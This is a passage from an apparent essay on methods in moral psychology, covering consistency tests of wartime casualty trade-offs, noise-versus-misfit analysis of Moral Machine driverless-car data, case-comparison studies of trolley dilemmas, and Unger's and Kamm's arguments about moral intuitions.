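These people did better than the simulated people who slipped once, which is surprising given how often people change their answers when researchers repeat a dilemma. One reason may be that a simulated slip could be any option, whereas a real person who wavers will probably pick a neighbouring one. Participants also answered everything in about 15 minutes, so the study shows only that they were consistent within one sitting. They might have followed a different standard a week later.

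The result also depends on what the researchers assume people are ranking. Participants saw numbers of deaths, which Guzmán and colleagues converted into lives saved before running the test. Consider someone who picks (2, 2) in both of the scenarios described above. If she is ranking lives saved, she has chosen the same basket twice and is perfectly consistent. But more civilians and fewer soldiers were at risk in the second scenario, so the deaths differ:

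- In the first scenario, she accepted the deaths of 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers, and rejected an option that would have killed 2 million of each.
- In the second, she accepted the deaths of 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers, and rejected an option that would have killed 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers.

If she is ranking deaths, she prefers 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers dying to 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers dying, and prefers the second outcome to 2 million of each dying. She has therefore ranked the first outcome above the third, though the only difference is that a million more soldiers die in the first. So a person can pass the test on one description of the outcomes and fail it on another. The participant who picked (2, 2) and then (0, 5) fails on both.

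### When the ranking changes with the circumstances

Most participants (78%) gave different answers when the description of the war changed. Guzmán and colleagues had predicted the direction of these changes from what they called the logic of consent, the rule that people who willingly took part in a war should bear at least as much harm as people who did not. A participant broke this rule if she spared more civilians when they had supported the war than when they had opposed it, or saved more soldiers when they had volunteered than when they had been conscripted.

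Over the 21 scenarios, 69% of participants never broke the rule, compared with less than 1% of simulated people. The 69% also includes some people who could not have broken the rule, because they gave the same extreme answer every time. Of the other 1,378 participants, 62% never broke it.

The researchers also fitted a formula to the average answers. With one of its parameters rounded to 2, the formula says that people choose the available outcome with the highest value of

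√(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

where *α* is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 in the baseline, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Take a scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk. The fitted formula implies saving about 49% of the soldiers in the baseline, 61% if the civilians supported the war and 26% if the soldiers volunteered.

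So people were mostly consistent within each description, but used a different ranking for each. If researchers had pooled the answers and ignored consent, many of these people would have looked inconsistent, but the conflict disappears once consent is part of the description.

The same thing can happen with the trolley cases. Someone might turn a trolley onto one person to save two or more, but push a man off a footbridge only to save a hundred or more. His verdicts are consistent within each kind of case. If we describe outcomes only by who lives and who dies, he both accepts and rejects killing one person to save five. The contradiction disappears once we also record whether the victim was pushed.

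GARP can find conflicts within one setting. Someone who would push a man to save five people but not to save fifty has a problem that no difference between pushing and turning can explain. If a person's verdicts are orderly in both settings and differ only between them, random variation is a poor explanation of the split, and it is worth asking whether the difference between the settings matters. However, GARP does not determine which description to use, and a detailed enough description would make the test impossible to fail.

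Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applied GARP to models' answers to five ethical questions over 161 rounds. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that fitting a function to a fixed set of preferences is too easy, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. Its experiments changed a statement in steps along a "ladder", where a coherent model should have preferred each version to the one before. The models were less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

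*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalising AI models during training when their choices score below 1 on the efficiency index. It recommends fixing a role or persona and testing consistency within it. That restriction seems important because a penalty applied regardless of context would push a model to treat conscripts and volunteers alike.

### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues argue that the mind has a "moral trade-off system", which unconsciously weighs competing values and picks the option that comes out as most right. They presented their results as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that people feel an emotional alarm against harming someone, while slower, deliberate reasoning favours saving the most lives. Cushman and Greene had suggested that people experience the alarm as an absolute demand, which they cannot trade off against other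 values, though they called the idea speculative and asked for a test. If the idea were correct, nobody should feel that it is right to bomb some of the civilians. People often chose such compromises, which is strong evidence against it.

Greene objected that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he also said that the theory allows people to respond to the numbers at stake, and he cited earlier work in which emotional reactions and calculations about lives combine into a single judgement. Cosmides and colleagues replied that he had missed their main point, that people's compromises satisfied GARP. They said his earlier work had tested only extreme options and described no process that would pick the best available compromise each time. They concluded that no version of his theory could explain the results.

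The reply is right that Greene's theory needs to explain the consistency as well as the compromises. But "no version" is too strong. Suppose emotion and calculation combine into one score for each option, more lives of either kind always raise that score, and people choose the option with the highest score. Their choices will then satisfy GARP, whatever produced the score. The simulations do not rule this out, because those representing Greene's theory treated compromises as accidents or let people switch unpredictably between extremes. Greene has since written, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), that the dual-process theory gets much right but needs revision.

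Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced consistent compromises, since a person would have to check each new answer against up to 435 preferences revealed by earlier ones. But someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers will satisfy GARP, apart from the effects of rounding, without remembering any earlier answers. Participants on average did not follow this exact rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, the example shows that consistent compromises do not require an unconscious calculation, so satisfying GARP does not establish what kind of thinking produced them.

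### How much of a theory's error is noise

GARP suits cases where people choose between amounts of things, such as lives saved. Most moral dilemmas differ in ways that are harder to quantify, such as who the victims are and what they were doing. For these, researchers can write down a theory, use it to predict verdicts and study the predictions that turn out wrong. But even a perfect theory would get some verdicts wrong, because people's answers vary.

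Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, separate the two sources of error. Let *y* be a person's verdict, coded as 1 for accepting an act and 0 for rejecting it. Let *f* be the true probability that someone accepts it, and *g* the probability that the theory predicts. Then, on average,

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + noise variance

The left side is the theory's squared error. The first term on the right is its true misfit, which a better theory could remove. The noise variance would remain even if the theory were perfect.

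In an invented example, each person has an 80% chance of accepting an act, and the theory predicts 60%. The theory's squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. The noise variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.04 is the theory's misfit, which equals the square of the 0.2 gap between 80% and 60%.

Researchers do not know the 80% in advance, but they can estimate the noise by asking people the same questions again. With verdicts coded this way, the noise variance is half the share of answers that change on repetition, so if 32% change, it is 0.16. Subtracting the noise from the theory's error leaves 0.04, which is error from something the researchers have missed, though the subtraction can't identify it.

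Researchers can train a flexible model for this, such as a neural network, which can find patterns that nobody specified beforehand. If it predicts 70%, its squared error is 0.17, so it has recovered 0.03 of the missing 0.04. Researchers can then look for a missing feature in the cases where its predictions differ most from the theory's. The remaining 0.01 may come from a lack of data, or from something they never recorded.

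Noise and unrecorded features are easy to confuse. An acceptance rate of 80% could mean that each person accepts the act 80% of the time, or that four people in five always accept it and the fifth always rejects it, perhaps because of different religious beliefs. If each person answers once and nobody records their religion, the answers have a variance of 0.16 in both cases, and all of it looks like noise. Only asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, since 32% of answers would change in the first and none in the second.

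Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the same point about prediction in general. Being right 55% of the time is very good for predicting whether a share price will rise, but very bad for predicting where a planet will be, because past prices contain only a small part of what affects future ones. They therefore compare a theory with the best prediction that anyone could make from the recorded features. They call the result the theory's completeness:

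completeness = (*naive error* − *theory's error*) / (*naive error* − *best achievable error*)

In the invented example, always predicting 50% would give a naive error of 0.25. The theory's completeness is then (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.25 − 0.16), or about 56%. Researchers who do not know the best achievable error can substitute the error of a flexible model, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes. Here, that would make the theory look 63% complete, because the flexible model's error is higher than the best achievable error.

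Fudenberg and colleagues found that completeness varied widely. A leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete, even though its predictions were often far off, so a researcher should look for features the data don't record. The best theory they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, so a researcher should look for overlooked patterns in the existing data.

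### Fifteen million decisions about driverless cars

Agrawal and colleagues applied their method to the Moral Machine, the website that also hosted the 42-country trolley survey. In its main experiment, visitors decide which of two groups a driverless car should kill. The groups can include children, doctors, criminals and pets, and some characters are crossing the road illegally. The researchers used 15,226,477 decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

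Their starting theory gave each type of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if saving a group required the car to swerve, and another if the group was crossing illegally. They then trained a neural network on the same information. The simple theory predicted better with small samples, but the network did better once there was enough data.

| Model | Correct predictions |
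|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values and penalties, after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The network's advantage over the starting theory was only 1.2 percentage points, but in a data set of this size that is about 180,000 decisions. Agrawal and colleagues show that looking for the theory's errors in the dilemmas where it disagreed most with people's answers can mislead. In the dilemma with the largest disagreement, the car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 people who judged it, 99.4% chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did.

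The researchers treated this result as noise. Random variation could hardly shift 649 independent answers that far, so a fault in the data seems more likely. Either way, adding a rule for it would have been a mistake. The network, which had learned from all the other dilemmas, predicted 17%, fairly close to the theory's 12%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the network instead of with the raw answers. They called this scientific regret minimization, where "regret" means avoidable error in the theory's predictions. The comparison works best when the network's errors are small relative to the noise.

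The network classed the strange result as an outlier because it did not fit the results for similar dilemmas. A real distinction that applied to only one dilemma would look much the same, so the network might remove it as noise. Researchers can check for this by testing the odd dilemma again with new participants.

The theory's predictions differed most from the network's when a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The theory predicted that most people would let the car kill the human, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and a pet. Most people instead saved the human. The theory gave each feature the same weight in every case, which is the mistake Kagan warned against. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals regardless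 of the other features. After further comparisons, they added rules about age, sex, fitness and social status, and then rules for combinations of features. After four rounds, the theory predicted as well as the network, and people could still read its rules.

Searching a large data set for patterns will turn up some that are not real. So the researchers recruited 2,086 new people and tested three of their findings in experiments with preregistered predictions.

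- **Criminals:** The rule favouring humans over animals did not fully apply to criminals. People chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal less often than the others in all 18 comparisons, by 11% to 28%.
- **Children:** People were more lenient towards children crossing illegally when no adult was with them. The researchers predicted four differences of this kind and found three. They also predicted no difference in eight other comparisons, and one of those showed a difference.
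- **Missing signals:** Some dilemmas had no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. When a woman or an athlete was in the car's path, people saved them about halfway between as often as they did when the crossing was legal and when it was illegal. When a man or a large person was in its path, people treated them almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight predictions held.

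These experiments are good evidence that the patterns are real, at least in dilemmas like those on the website. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) has since automated much of the method. It uses *Centaur* (2024), an AI model of human behaviour, to find where a simpler theory falls short, and a language model to propose revisions. On one decision-making task, the revised theories predicted people's choices about as well as the noise in those choices allows.

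### Orderly prejudice

Both tests check whether people's verdicts are orderly, so a consistent prejudice can pass them. Suppose a participant in the war study counts each civilian of her own religion as one life and each civilian of another religion as half a life. She could answer all 21 scenarios about each group without violating GARP, and her answers would always shift in the same direction between groups. Her results would look just like those of someone who cares about consent. Guzmán and colleagues could call the response to consent coherent only because they had already assumed that consent matters. *Incoherent Values?* similarly says that trusting another agent requires confidence that its values are reasonable as well as coherent.

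Agrawal and colleagues found that people were lenient towards children, and suggest a reason that many legal systems recognise, which is that children often do not understand that they are doing wrong. They also suggest that, when there was no signal, people wanted to save the woman or the athlete, and so gave them a benefit of the doubt that they denied to the man or the large person. The leniency towards children looks like a distinction worth keeping, while the second pattern looks like a bias. The statistics do little to tell them apart, because the same method found both, new participants confirmed both, and a model that included both would predict people's verdicts better than one that left either out.

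## Put the two cases side by side and see what people revise

A prejudice and a sound distinction can both produce orderly verdicts. To help tell them apart, researchers show someone the two cases together, or point out that she has judged them differently, and record what she changes. Giving up one of her verdicts may suggest, but does not prove, that the verdict was a mistake.

### From two responses to a revision

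Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this kind of thinking moral consistency reasoning. They offer it both as a description of how people resolve clashes between their verdicts and as advice on how to do it. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, sets out their model in five steps, which we can apply to the Norwegian family who took in Jan Baalsrud:

1. Two cases produce two quick responses. The mother feels that her family must surrender Jan, but that a family in Oslo must not surrender her son Marius.
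2. She notices that the cases look alike and looks for a difference that would justify her responses. One candidate would be that Jan is a stranger.
3. She checks whether that difference seems to matter. If it does not, she feels the clash and wants to resolve it.
4. She either revises the response she finds less convincing or proposes another difference.
5. If she proposes one, she imagines a new case that removes it from the comparison, and starts again.

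Marius's example was a good choice because he would be a stranger to the family in Oslo, just as Jan was to Marius's family. His mother therefore could not defend her responses by saying that families owe less to strangers. The main difference between the cases was her attachment to the man in danger.

But the five steps do not determine which response to give up. As Paulo points out, someone who sees the case as being about helping people in danger will say that the mother was wrong to want to surrender Jan. Someone who sees it as being about protecting one's family may say that she was right, and that her love for Marius distorted her judgement of what the family in Oslo ought to do.

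Checking a difference by how it feels is the weakest part of the method. A feature can change people's verdicts and still seem unimportant when they consider it by itself, as some people found with physical contact. If Kagan is right, a feature may also matter only in combination with something else, so it will look irrelevant in a new case that lacks the other factor.

People also tend to miss conflicts among their own verdicts. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* reports two preregistered experiments with UK-representative samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants recognised inconsistencies in other people's moral judgements more often than in their own. Spending longer checking other people's judgements explained only a fraction of the gap. Researchers who want to study revision should therefore point out the split, as Marius did,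 rather than wait for people to notice it.

### Comparing cases with cases, or with principles

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made central to moral philosophy, is the better-known method for dealing with moral conflicts. A person starts with verdicts she is confident about and principles that seem to explain them. When a principle conflicts with a verdict, she adjusts one of them, and she continues until they all fit together. Someone who believes in always saving the most lives but condemns pushing the man off the footbridge would have to narrow the principle or accept that pushing him is right.

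In reflective equilibrium, people need a stated principle before they have anything to adjust. Consistency reasoning needs only two cases, so it is better suited to unstated distinctions. For example, the Norwegian family may have objected to using Marius as a means of escaping danger even if they had never thought of the doctrine of double effect.

Paulo accepts the model as largely correct for pairs of similar cases, but thinks it covers too little. Most moral problems come up one at a time, so a person has to remember or invent a second case before she can begin. The method also stops once she has resolved the conflict. She may learn which response to give up, but she still has no rule for the next case.

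Paulo's remedy borrows from common-law courts, which settle a case by stating a rule that later courts apply. A later court can "distinguish" its own case by narrowing the rule so that it no longer covers that case. Paulo cites two limits that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz places on this narrowing. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the original case.

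Suppose someone accepts turning the trolley because she thinks one may kill one person to save five. To reject the push, she adds "unless the plan needs the victim's body". The narrower rule still permits turning the trolley, so it stays within both limits. It also commits her to rejecting the turn in Thomson's loop case, where the man's body has to stop the trolley. If she isn't willing to do that, she has not yet found the difference she is responding to. The exception "unless there is a bridge" also stays within both limits, so distinguishing does not screen out bad reasons, though it does make people say what they are relying on and apply it to other cases.

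Philosophers also disagree about how much consistency reasoning achieves. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May count it among the kinds of reasoning that can improve attitudes on issues such as gay rights and meat consumption. Critics reply that neither the general evidence about reasoning nor the historical examples establish that it has caused much moral progress. Evidence that it often changes minds would not show that the changes are improvements.

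### What people give up

In *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, Lombrozo (2009) tested what happens when people see the two classic cases together. She assigned 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, to judge turning a train, pushing a man in front of it, or both. Those who judged both cases read both before rating either. Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely not permissible) to 6 (definitely permissible).

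| | Turning the train | Pushing the man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 4.42 | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Judged together | 4.20 | 2.63 | 1.57 |

Both verdicts moved towards the middle, but more than three quarters of the gap remained. The order of the cases also still mattered. People rated turning the train 4.59 on average when that case came first and 3.80 when the push came first, even though they had read both cases before answering.

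Lombrozo had also asked participants whether acts such as lying, torture and murder are always wrong, or are permissible or even obligatory when they do more good than harm. Those who relied more on consequences rated the two cases more similarly when they saw them together, while the others gave much the same ratings as people who had seen only one case. So the comparison mainly affected people who already leaned towards a principle that treats the cases alike, rather than exposing a mistake that everyone could recognise.

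In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) report three experiments they ran with two colleagues on two moral dilemmas. In the "divert" case, a switch sends a boxcar away from three workmen and onto one. In the "drop" case, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a man in front of a boxcar, saving five others. Some participants saw only one case, while others were asked to imagine standing between two tracks with both emergencies unfolding and time to use only one switch.

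In the first experiment, with 300 people, 75.5% of those who saw only the divert case would use the switch, compared with 41% of those who saw only the drop case. We can use these figures to estimate what people would have done in the combined case if they had kept their verdicts. Assume the groups were alike and that everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. Then 41% accept both acts and would choose to drop the man, because that saves more people. Another 34.5% accept only diverting and would divert, and the remaining 24.5% accept neither and would do nothing.

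The table compares these predictions with what people chose. In the second experiment, some participants said what they would do and others said what they should do.

| | Drop: predicted, chosen | Divert: predicted, chosen | Neither: predicted, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 41%, 45% | 34.5%, 18.1% | 24.5%, 37.2% |
| Second, "would" | 41.4%, 42.5% | 46.1%, 23% | 12.5%, 34.5% |
| Second, "should" | 38.4%, 45.6% | 34.6%, 18.8% | 27%, 35.6% |

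Diverting lost about half of its predicted support each time, and most of the people who abandoned it did nothing instead. So people mainly revised their acceptance of diverting, which is also the less stable verdict when researchers change the order of the cases.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman explain this by which principles people can put into words. Only the intention principle favours diverting over both alternatives, and few people can state it. Two other principles are much easier to state: "save the most lives", which supports dropping the man, and "do no harm", which supports doing nothing. They suggest that comparing cases may split people into two camps, one that always accepts harm for the greater good and one that never does.

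The combined case, however, adds a fact that the original cases lack. Anyone who diverts the boxcar in it leaves five other people to die when a second switch could have saved them. A person might think it permissible to save three workmen but be unwilling to do so when she could save five others instead. She would then be responding to that new fact, and her verdicts on the original cases might be unchanged.

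Another problem is that dropping the man saves two more lives than diverting the boxcar. In the second experiment, participants also had to say what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 62 who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. In the third experiment, people rated diverting as more moral when they saw only one case (6.04 out of 10, against 5.00 for dropping), but slightly favoured dropping when they compared the two. Someone could think that using a man's body makes an act worse and still think that saving two more lives outweighs this. If each switch saved five people, the comparison would be a better test of whether the distinction still mattered to people.

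A verdict on one case can also lead people to revise a general principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people about a surgeon's choice to kill one patient and use his organs to save five, which most people reject. Participants then rated their agreement that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. They agreed less than a control group who had not read the transplant case, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately afterward and 0.59 about six hours later.

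In a second experiment, the researchers asked some participants about the principle only after the delay. If we randomly pick one participant who had read the transplant case and one control, the control agrees more with the principle about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A wish to look consistent can hardly explain this, since the researchers had hidden the case among unrelated stories and asked about the principle hours later.

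Only about a third of participants returned for the later session in each experiment. Some may have understood "whatever means necessary" to exclude killing patients until they read the case, so their lower ratings might reflect a clearer reading of the principle. The design also could not show whether people revised their verdict on the transplant case, because they judged it once and afterwards rated only the principle.

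### Why a revision may not correct a mistake

Comparing cases can remove a distortion. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe a hiring experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which people who assessed candidates one at a time preferred men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones. When they compared candidates side by side, they chose by performance. Hardly anyone would say that the comparison made them overlook a sound distinction.

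But people may also abandon a sound distinction because they cannot defend it. An English speaker who cannot explain why "a red big ball" sounds wrong should not start saying it. The value of a revision as evidence depends on how often people give up good distinctions under the same pressure. In odds form:

odds of a mistake after revision = odds before × (*share who revise mistaken splits* / *share who revise sound splits*)

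Suppose that 60% of people revise a mistaken distinction when they see both cases, but 45% also revise a sound distinction that they cannot explain. If we start with a 50% probability that a distinction is mistaken, a person's revision raises it only to 57%. If just 10% would revise a sound distinction, the probability rises to 86%. These figures are invented, but researchers could estimate the 45% by running the same procedure on a distinction that almost everyone accepts. For example, bluffing a friend out of money at poker seems different from lying to him about a car you are selling him, though people may need a moment to explain that poker players agree to be bluffed. If many people gave up that distinction when pressed, the procedure would be a poor guide to the trolley cases.

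Asking for reasons may even make judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, and who seem to have given too much weight to whatever was easy to put into words. We can't measure the damage to moral verdicts in the same way, because there is no agreed panel of moral experts, but the explanation for the collapse in support for diverting is much the same.

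Good arguments for a new verdict don't show that a person holds it. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 volunteers a survey of moral opinions. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people who had agreed with a statement appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, a failure known as moral choice blindness, and many argued for the view they had just rejected. People who can sincerely defend an answer they never gave can presumably also defend a revision they made only to satisfy an interviewer.

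People's judgment of how alike two cases are may shift to suit their verdict. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016), in *Deontological Coherence*, draw on research into coherence shifts, in which people adjust their other beliefs to fit the conclusion they are moving towards. In an earlier experiment by Holyoak and Dan Simon, people decided a libel case about a message on an electronic bulletin board. As they settled on a verdict, their opinions shifted to support it, including on whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. If someone revises a verdict and then says "I can see no difference between these cases", the revision may be what made the cases seem alike. Researchers should ask how alike the cases seem before they ask for verdicts, or ask one group about likeness and another for verdicts.

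People may lose something by resolving a conflict too early. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) argues that inconsistency can be a productive part of moral thought. Kamm similarly advises philosophers not to dismiss verdicts as errors just because they conflict with a simple principle that explains some of the others. She tells them to assume that a different principle can account for all the verdicts, and to be prepared for it to surprise them.

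### Which revisions to trust

A trustworthy revision should last, because a person who really thought she had made a mistake should still think so a month later. The six hours in the experiments by Horne and colleagues are enough to rule out a passing mood, but too short to test this. Researchers can ask about both cases again after several weeks, separately and mixed in with other cases, without reminding people of their earlier answers. They also need a comparison group that never saw the cases side by side, because some people change their answers anyway.

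The direction of the revision should not depend on which case came first. Imagine 200 people who accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man. Researchers remind half of them of their verdict on turning first, and 40 of these 100 decide that pushing is permissible after all. They remind the other half of their verdict on pushing first, and 40 of these decide that turning is wrong. Eighty people have become consistent, but they did so by extending whichever verdict they were reminded of first. If about 40 in each group had given up the same verdict, that would be better evidence that the comparison had revealed something about that verdict.

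Researchers should also test whether a revised verdict holds up once the person hears a possible reason for treating the two cases differently. The researcher tells her that one man's body stops the trolley while the other man dies as a side effect, and gives her the best short arguments for and against treating this difference as important. If she returns to her original verdicts, she may have abandoned them only because she couldn't state the difference. She may also be suggestible, so the researcher should offer other people who revised their verdicts a poor reason, such as the presence of a bridge. If they go back just as readily, her return is weak evidence that she was relying on a distinction she couldn't state.

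Lombrozo, Barak-Corren and Bazerman, and Horne and colleagues did not offer their participants such a difference, so we do not know how many who stopped favouring the divert option would have defended it if somebody had explained the intention principle to them.

People who refuse to revise need the same scrutiny. Some of Lombrozo's participants who didn't revise may have had a good reason for treating the cases differently, and others may not have felt any conflict.

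## Decide whether the feature deserves weight

Researchers might establish that people judge pushing the man more harshly than turning the trolley, that the difference persists when the cases are repeated and reworded, and that much of it depends on personal force combined with using the man as a means. They still wouldn't know whether people are right to care about those things. Answering that question requires moral argument, and philosophers disagree about how much such an argument may rely on verdicts about cases.

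### Singer's pond and Unger's envelope

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries do wrong when they fail to help the distant poor. He started from the general premise that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything comparably important. In his best-known example, a child is drowning in a pond, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible to walk past just to keep one's clothes clean.

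Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, explains why this did not settle the matter. In his second case, "the Envelope", UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send it, and you throw the letter away. Almost everyone judges that this isn't wrong at all. A critic can therefore say that the verdict on the pond reflects a narrower duty, such as one to rescue certain people, and that the verdict on the Envelope counts against Singer's premise.

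Unger distinguishes two approaches to such conflicts. Preservationists think nearly all our verdicts on cases reflect our basic moral values, so any principle has to fit those verdicts, however complicated it becomes. Liberationists think many verdicts come from other sources and may even conflict with our values. Unger is a liberationist, and he thinks throwing away the envelope is seriously wrong. He admits that liberationists doubt verdicts on cases because those verdicts conflict with moral convictions they already hold. To persuade anyone who doesn't share those convictions, he needs independent evidence that something has distorted the verdict on the Envelope.

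He looks for it by comparing the Envelope with "the Vintage Sedan". You have restored an old Mercedes, your one luxury, and while driving it you meet a man with a badly wounded leg. He will keep the leg if you drive him to a hospital, but his blood will ruin the leather seats, and repairing them would cost over $5,000. You drive away and he loses the leg. People judge this very seriously wrong, although almost everything seems to make it more excusable than refusing to help in the Envelope. Helping would have cost fifty times as much and saved one leg instead of thirty lives. The man was also an adult who had cut himself while trespassing, whereas the children had done nothing to cause their situation.

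Unger's figure of about $3 to save a life was far too low, as he suspected it might be, and charity evaluators now put it at several thousand dollars. But the puzzle doesn't depend on the figure, because if the letter had asked for $5,000 to save one child, the choice would still be between saving a life and saving a leg for the same money.

He then looks for a difference that could justify the split, mostly by changing one feature at a time.

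| Possible relevant difference | New case | Usual verdict on refusing to help |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | UNICEF writes to you at a holiday compound in Haiti, and some of the dying children are just over the wall | Not wrong |
| Distance, and seeing the need for yourself | The wounded man is ten miles away and calls you on a CB radio | Seriously wrong |
| Nationality | You are driving through Bolivia and the wounded man is Bolivian | Seriously wrong |
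| Being the only person who can help | Three richer drivers, all closer to the man, also hear him and refuse | Seriously wrong |

None of these differences explains the split. Unger concludes that people mostly respond to how conspicuous the need is, which doesn't seem a good reason to let someone die. He also blames "futility thinking", the sense that a rescue is pointless when so many others will die anyway. In one series of cases, you find a remote village where ten people will soon die of a curable disease, and you can save them only by stealing a million dollars from a billionaire. Most people approve of the theft, and still do when there are three such villages and you can save only one. When there are three hundred, and nearly 3,000 people will die whatever you do, most condemn the theft, although it saves ten lives in every version.

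The village cases are a good controlled series, and it is hard to see why ten lives should matter less because others are beyond help. The evidence about what "most people" think is weaker, because Unger questioned students, colleagues and friends informally, and a psychologist who tried to find graduate students to run proper experiments got no volunteers. *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* quotes a 1999 discussion of Unger's book in which Singer called Unger's explanations "devastating" for the view that we should take our responses to cases as evidence. That goes too far, because conspicuousness could distort verdicts about giving to charity without distorting verdicts about pushing people off bridges.

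### Adding options between the two cases

In a separate argument about trolleys, Unger adds options between the acceptable act and the unacceptable one. He begins with an ordinary two-option case. A runaway trolley will kill six people unless you turn a dial that starts a heavy man's roller skates and sends him into its path, where he will stop the trolley and die. Most people think sending him is terribly wrong.

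In the expanded case you can still do nothing or send in the skater, but you can also switch the trolley onto a track where it will kill three people, or divert a second, lighter trolley into the first, which will derail both and kill the second trolley's two passengers. Most people now say sending in the skater is good. Yet when Unger shows them both cases and asks them to compare the two acts, they say there is no moral difference. So they approve of the act in one case, condemn it in the other, and think it is morally the same in both.

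He considers two explanations. According to the liberation hypothesis, people faced with only two options see the danger as a problem for the six on the track and the skater as an outsider. The extra options connect him to the others step by step, through people on another track and then people in another trolley, until everyone seems to have an equal claim. According to the fanaticism hypothesis, the extra options disorient people, so they care only about reducing losses and forget a prohibition they really accept.

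Unger tested whether people simply favor the option that hurts the fewest people. In his version, every option hurts only one person, but each injury is less severe than the one before, and in the last option the skater loses a foot. Most people still approved of sending him in. The number of people hurt therefore can't explain their approval, but a contrast effect still could, since the last option looks mild beside the others.

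Barak-Corren and Bazerman came closest to a proper experiment with a combined case, in which people could divert one boxcar, drop a man in front of another, or do nothing. Support for dropping the man was barely higher than people's separate verdicts predicted, and more people than predicted chose to do nothing, which does not look like liberation. But the case had only one intermediate option, and Unger reports that people still reject sending in the skater when the only addition is the switch that kills three, so a fair test would need the whole series of options.

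### Kamm's search for a hidden principle

Frances Kamm has done more than any other philosopher to show what preservationism can achieve. Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, calls her book *Intricate Ethics* a tour de force of the approach. Kamm follows her own advice and assumes that a hidden principle fits all the verdicts. She uses her own verdicts rather than those from surveys because she thinks people learn more by analysing the grounds of their own judgements.

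In an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, Frances Kamm says she pictures a case in detail until a verdict comes to her, then asks which factor produced it. In one case, a doctor and a janitor need the same organ, and the doctor would go on to save five other patients. She thinks the doctor should not get priority, which suggests that people's usefulness to others should not count. In another case, she has several organs to distribute but is too weak to cross a river to five people who need them. The first organ can save either A or B, and only B would then be strong enough to take the rest across. Here she thinks she may favour B, so usefulness seems to count when it helps to distribute what she has to give.

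For the trolley cases she has proposed, roughly, that a greater good may cause a lesser harm, but that one may not harm some people so that good will come to others. The five are saved as soon as the trolley turns away from them, and that turn then kills the man on the side track. On the footbridge, the harm to the man comes first and the rescue depends on it.

Kamm does not think that fitting the verdicts is enough. The man dies in both cases, so she asks why the order of events should matter. Her tentative answer is that setting a person's fate against the good of other people differs from setting it against a chain of mere means, which have no worth in themselves. She told Voorhoeve that she later wondered what this difference amounted to. Baruch Brody, another philosopher, had suggested that she need not look for a deeper reason, since he was surer of the verdicts than of any theory behind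 them. She disagreed, because everyone could be wrong in the same way, as people are about probability. When Hauser told her that people in different cultures give the same trolley verdicts, she was worried rather than reassured.

Kamm also accepts that once we find the principles behind our verdicts, we may conclude that the verdicts are not worth keeping. So she and Unger disagree less about whether a verdict can be mistaken than about how hard to look for a justification before giving the verdict up. When a principle that fits her verdicts seems unimportant, she first assumes that she is missing something. This patience has led to some good distinctions, but it also makes it hard to tell when the search has failed.

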